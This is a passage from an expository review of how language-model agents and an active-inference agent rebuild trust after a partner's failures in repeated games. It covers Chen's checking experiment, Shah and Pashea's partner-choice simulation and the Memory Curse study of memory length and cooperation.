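The averaging partly explains the Opus figure, because when D failed in games 4 and 5, three of the nine games averaged came before the first failure. In games 9 to 11, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D after the mid-series failures and 55% after the early ones. Chen does not report this figure for the spread failures, so it is unclear whether clustering affected Opus once D had earned some trust.

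Even where clustering had a clear effect, these figures are averages over a series and don't measure how long suspicion lasted. The best evidence of lasting suspicion comes from GPT-5.1. In games 9 to 11, it still aimed 92% of its checks at D after failures in games 4 and 5, compared with 82% after failures in games 1 and 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern, at 43% and 21%. For these two models, failures after a good start left more suspicion than failures at the beginning. Opus showed the opposite pattern, and Chen reports a weak difference in the same direction as Opus for Sonnet. In this respect the Claude models resemble the people in the experiments by Lount and colleagues, who found it hardest to get over a betrayal at the start.

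An observer who only counts failures would react the same way to both schedules, and one who gradually forgets would be warier after the spread failures, because one of them is more recent. Chen takes the agents' greater wariness after consecutive failures as a sign that they do more than count. This might still be sensible reasoning, since two wrong answers in a row are better evidence of a lasting fault than two isolated ones.

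### When payoffs recover but trust may not

Chen's agents cannot leave D for another partner, but the agent in Shah and Pashea's simulation can choose among four partners each round. It uses active inference rather than a language model. In active inference, an agent updates its beliefs about things it can't observe and chooses actions that it expects to lead to the results it prefers. Shah and Pashea's agent keeps separate beliefs about each partner, and its level of confidence determines how firmly it acts on those beliefs.

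One partner was a trusting cooperator for the first 80 rounds, initially cooperating 95% of the time. It then became a hostile exploiter for 40 rounds, cooperating 10% of the time, before the experimenters restored its original character for the last 80 rounds. They tested six versions of the agent, with 20 runs each. One had no confidence mechanism, and the other five differed in how high the agent's confidence started and how strongly it reacted to surprises.

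| Starting confidence and reaction to surprises | Rounds in which the agent chose the reformed partner | Payoff compared with before the betrayal | Average rounds until it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, weak | 68% | 1.06 | 6.7 |
| High, weak | 61% | 1.01 | 7.9 |
| No confidence mechanism | 59% | 1.04 | 12.4 |
| Medium, strong (default) | 58% | 1.02 | 10.3 |
| High, strong | 58% | 0.99 | 3.5 |
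| Low, strong | 53% | 1.04 | 14.5 |

The return times leave out the runs in which the agent never went back. The payoff figures compare rounds 151–200 with rounds 50–80.

The agent's payoff could have recovered without any renewed trust. Investing the maximum of 5 points with a partner that cooperates 95% of the time earns the agent an average of 12.1 points a round. The same investment with a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, as the simulation's trusting "reciprocators" do, would earn 11.75 points, or 97% as much. If the agent never invested again, it would still earn 10 points a round, or 82% of the 12.1.

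The choice of partner is better evidence. An agent choosing at random would pick the reformed partner in 25% of rounds, and all six versions picked it more than twice as often, so they clearly went back to it. But Shah and Pashea don't report how often the agents picked this partner before the betrayal, so it is unclear whether they returned to it as often as before. An agent can also choose a partner and then invest nothing. The amount invested with the reformed partner would have been the best measure of trust, but the results on repair don't include it.

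The version without the confidence mechanism also returned, so the mechanism was not necessary for this recovery. The agent probably escaped the avoidance trap, in which someone who avoids a partner never learns that the partner has reformed, because it chose its plans partly at random. In runs without a scheduled betrayal, it picked the exploiter 24% of the time. An agent that always chose the partner it rated highest might never have returned.

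### How memory makes an agent's recovery unlike a person's

A person's memory of an offence fades gradually, while a language model's memory of a partner is whatever text its designer puts in the prompt. That text may contain every past move, the last few, a summary or nothing.

In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues had copies of seven models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many earlier rounds the agents could see, from 0 to 80. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80. By the paper's count, a longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. Some of these declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 38% to 35% in the trust game. Several models cooperated almost fully in the prisoner's dilemma regardless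 of how many rounds they saw.

A longer record of past rounds would not by itself make an agent less forgiving if the agent reacted in proportion to the share of defections in it. One defection is half of a two-round record but drops out after two rounds, while in an 80-round record it is only an eightieth but stays for 80 rounds, so the total reaction would be the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer records reduce forgiveness because of retaliation. When an agent retaliates, its own defection also enters the record, and both defections stay there long enough to prompt more.

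Researchers tested whether the length or the content of the agents' record of past rounds was keeping cooperation low. In the trust game, they kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested, so the recorded defections had been keeping it low. The agents no longer had a record of most of what had happened, however, so this was not forgiveness in the usual sense.

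Liu and colleagues also paired agents that saw two rounds with agents that saw 80. With Llama-4-Scout in the trust game, the agent that saw two rounds cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner. Written reasoning sometimes made the problem worse. With an 80-round record, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first. This result is not typical, because it comes from the game in which reasoning lowered this model's cooperation most.

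Training can also change how readily an agent cooperates. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in a different game, and its cooperation in the trust game with an 80-round record rose from 35% to 100%. They chose the examples for their reasoning, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate whatever its partner did. These experiments show how memory sustains a feud, but none included a partner that cheated and then reformed, so they don't measure how quickly good behaviour ends one.

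Wiping an agent's memory erases a partner's good behaviour as well as its failure. In Chen's game, Opus made 4.86 checks with no memory but only 2.11 after an early failure and a run of good games, so a reset at that point would make it check more. GPT-5.1 would check its teammates more after a reset but check D less. A reset helps a partner that failed only if the agent trusts it less with its record than it would with no record.

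An agent's running summary may keep a judgment about a partner after dropping the events that led to it. Chen suggests that an agent is more likely to write "D is unreliable" after two failures in a row than after isolated failures, which may not form such a clear pattern. If the agent copies that phrase from one summary to the next, later successes may do little to change it. Chen did not test this explanation, which would require giving some agents the full record of the same failures.

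Adding one earlier round to the prompt can also determine whether cooperation returns. Ufeoshi and colleagues told copies of Mistral Large 3 that one of them had just defected on the other. In all 30 trials without any earlier history, both copies apologised and then defected. In another 480 trials, the prompt also described the round before the defection. Both copies cooperated in 103 of these, almost all of them among the 120 trials where the earlier round had been one of mutual cooperation. The rate of mutual cooperation in those 120 trials was roughly 85%, compared with zero in the trials without earlier history.
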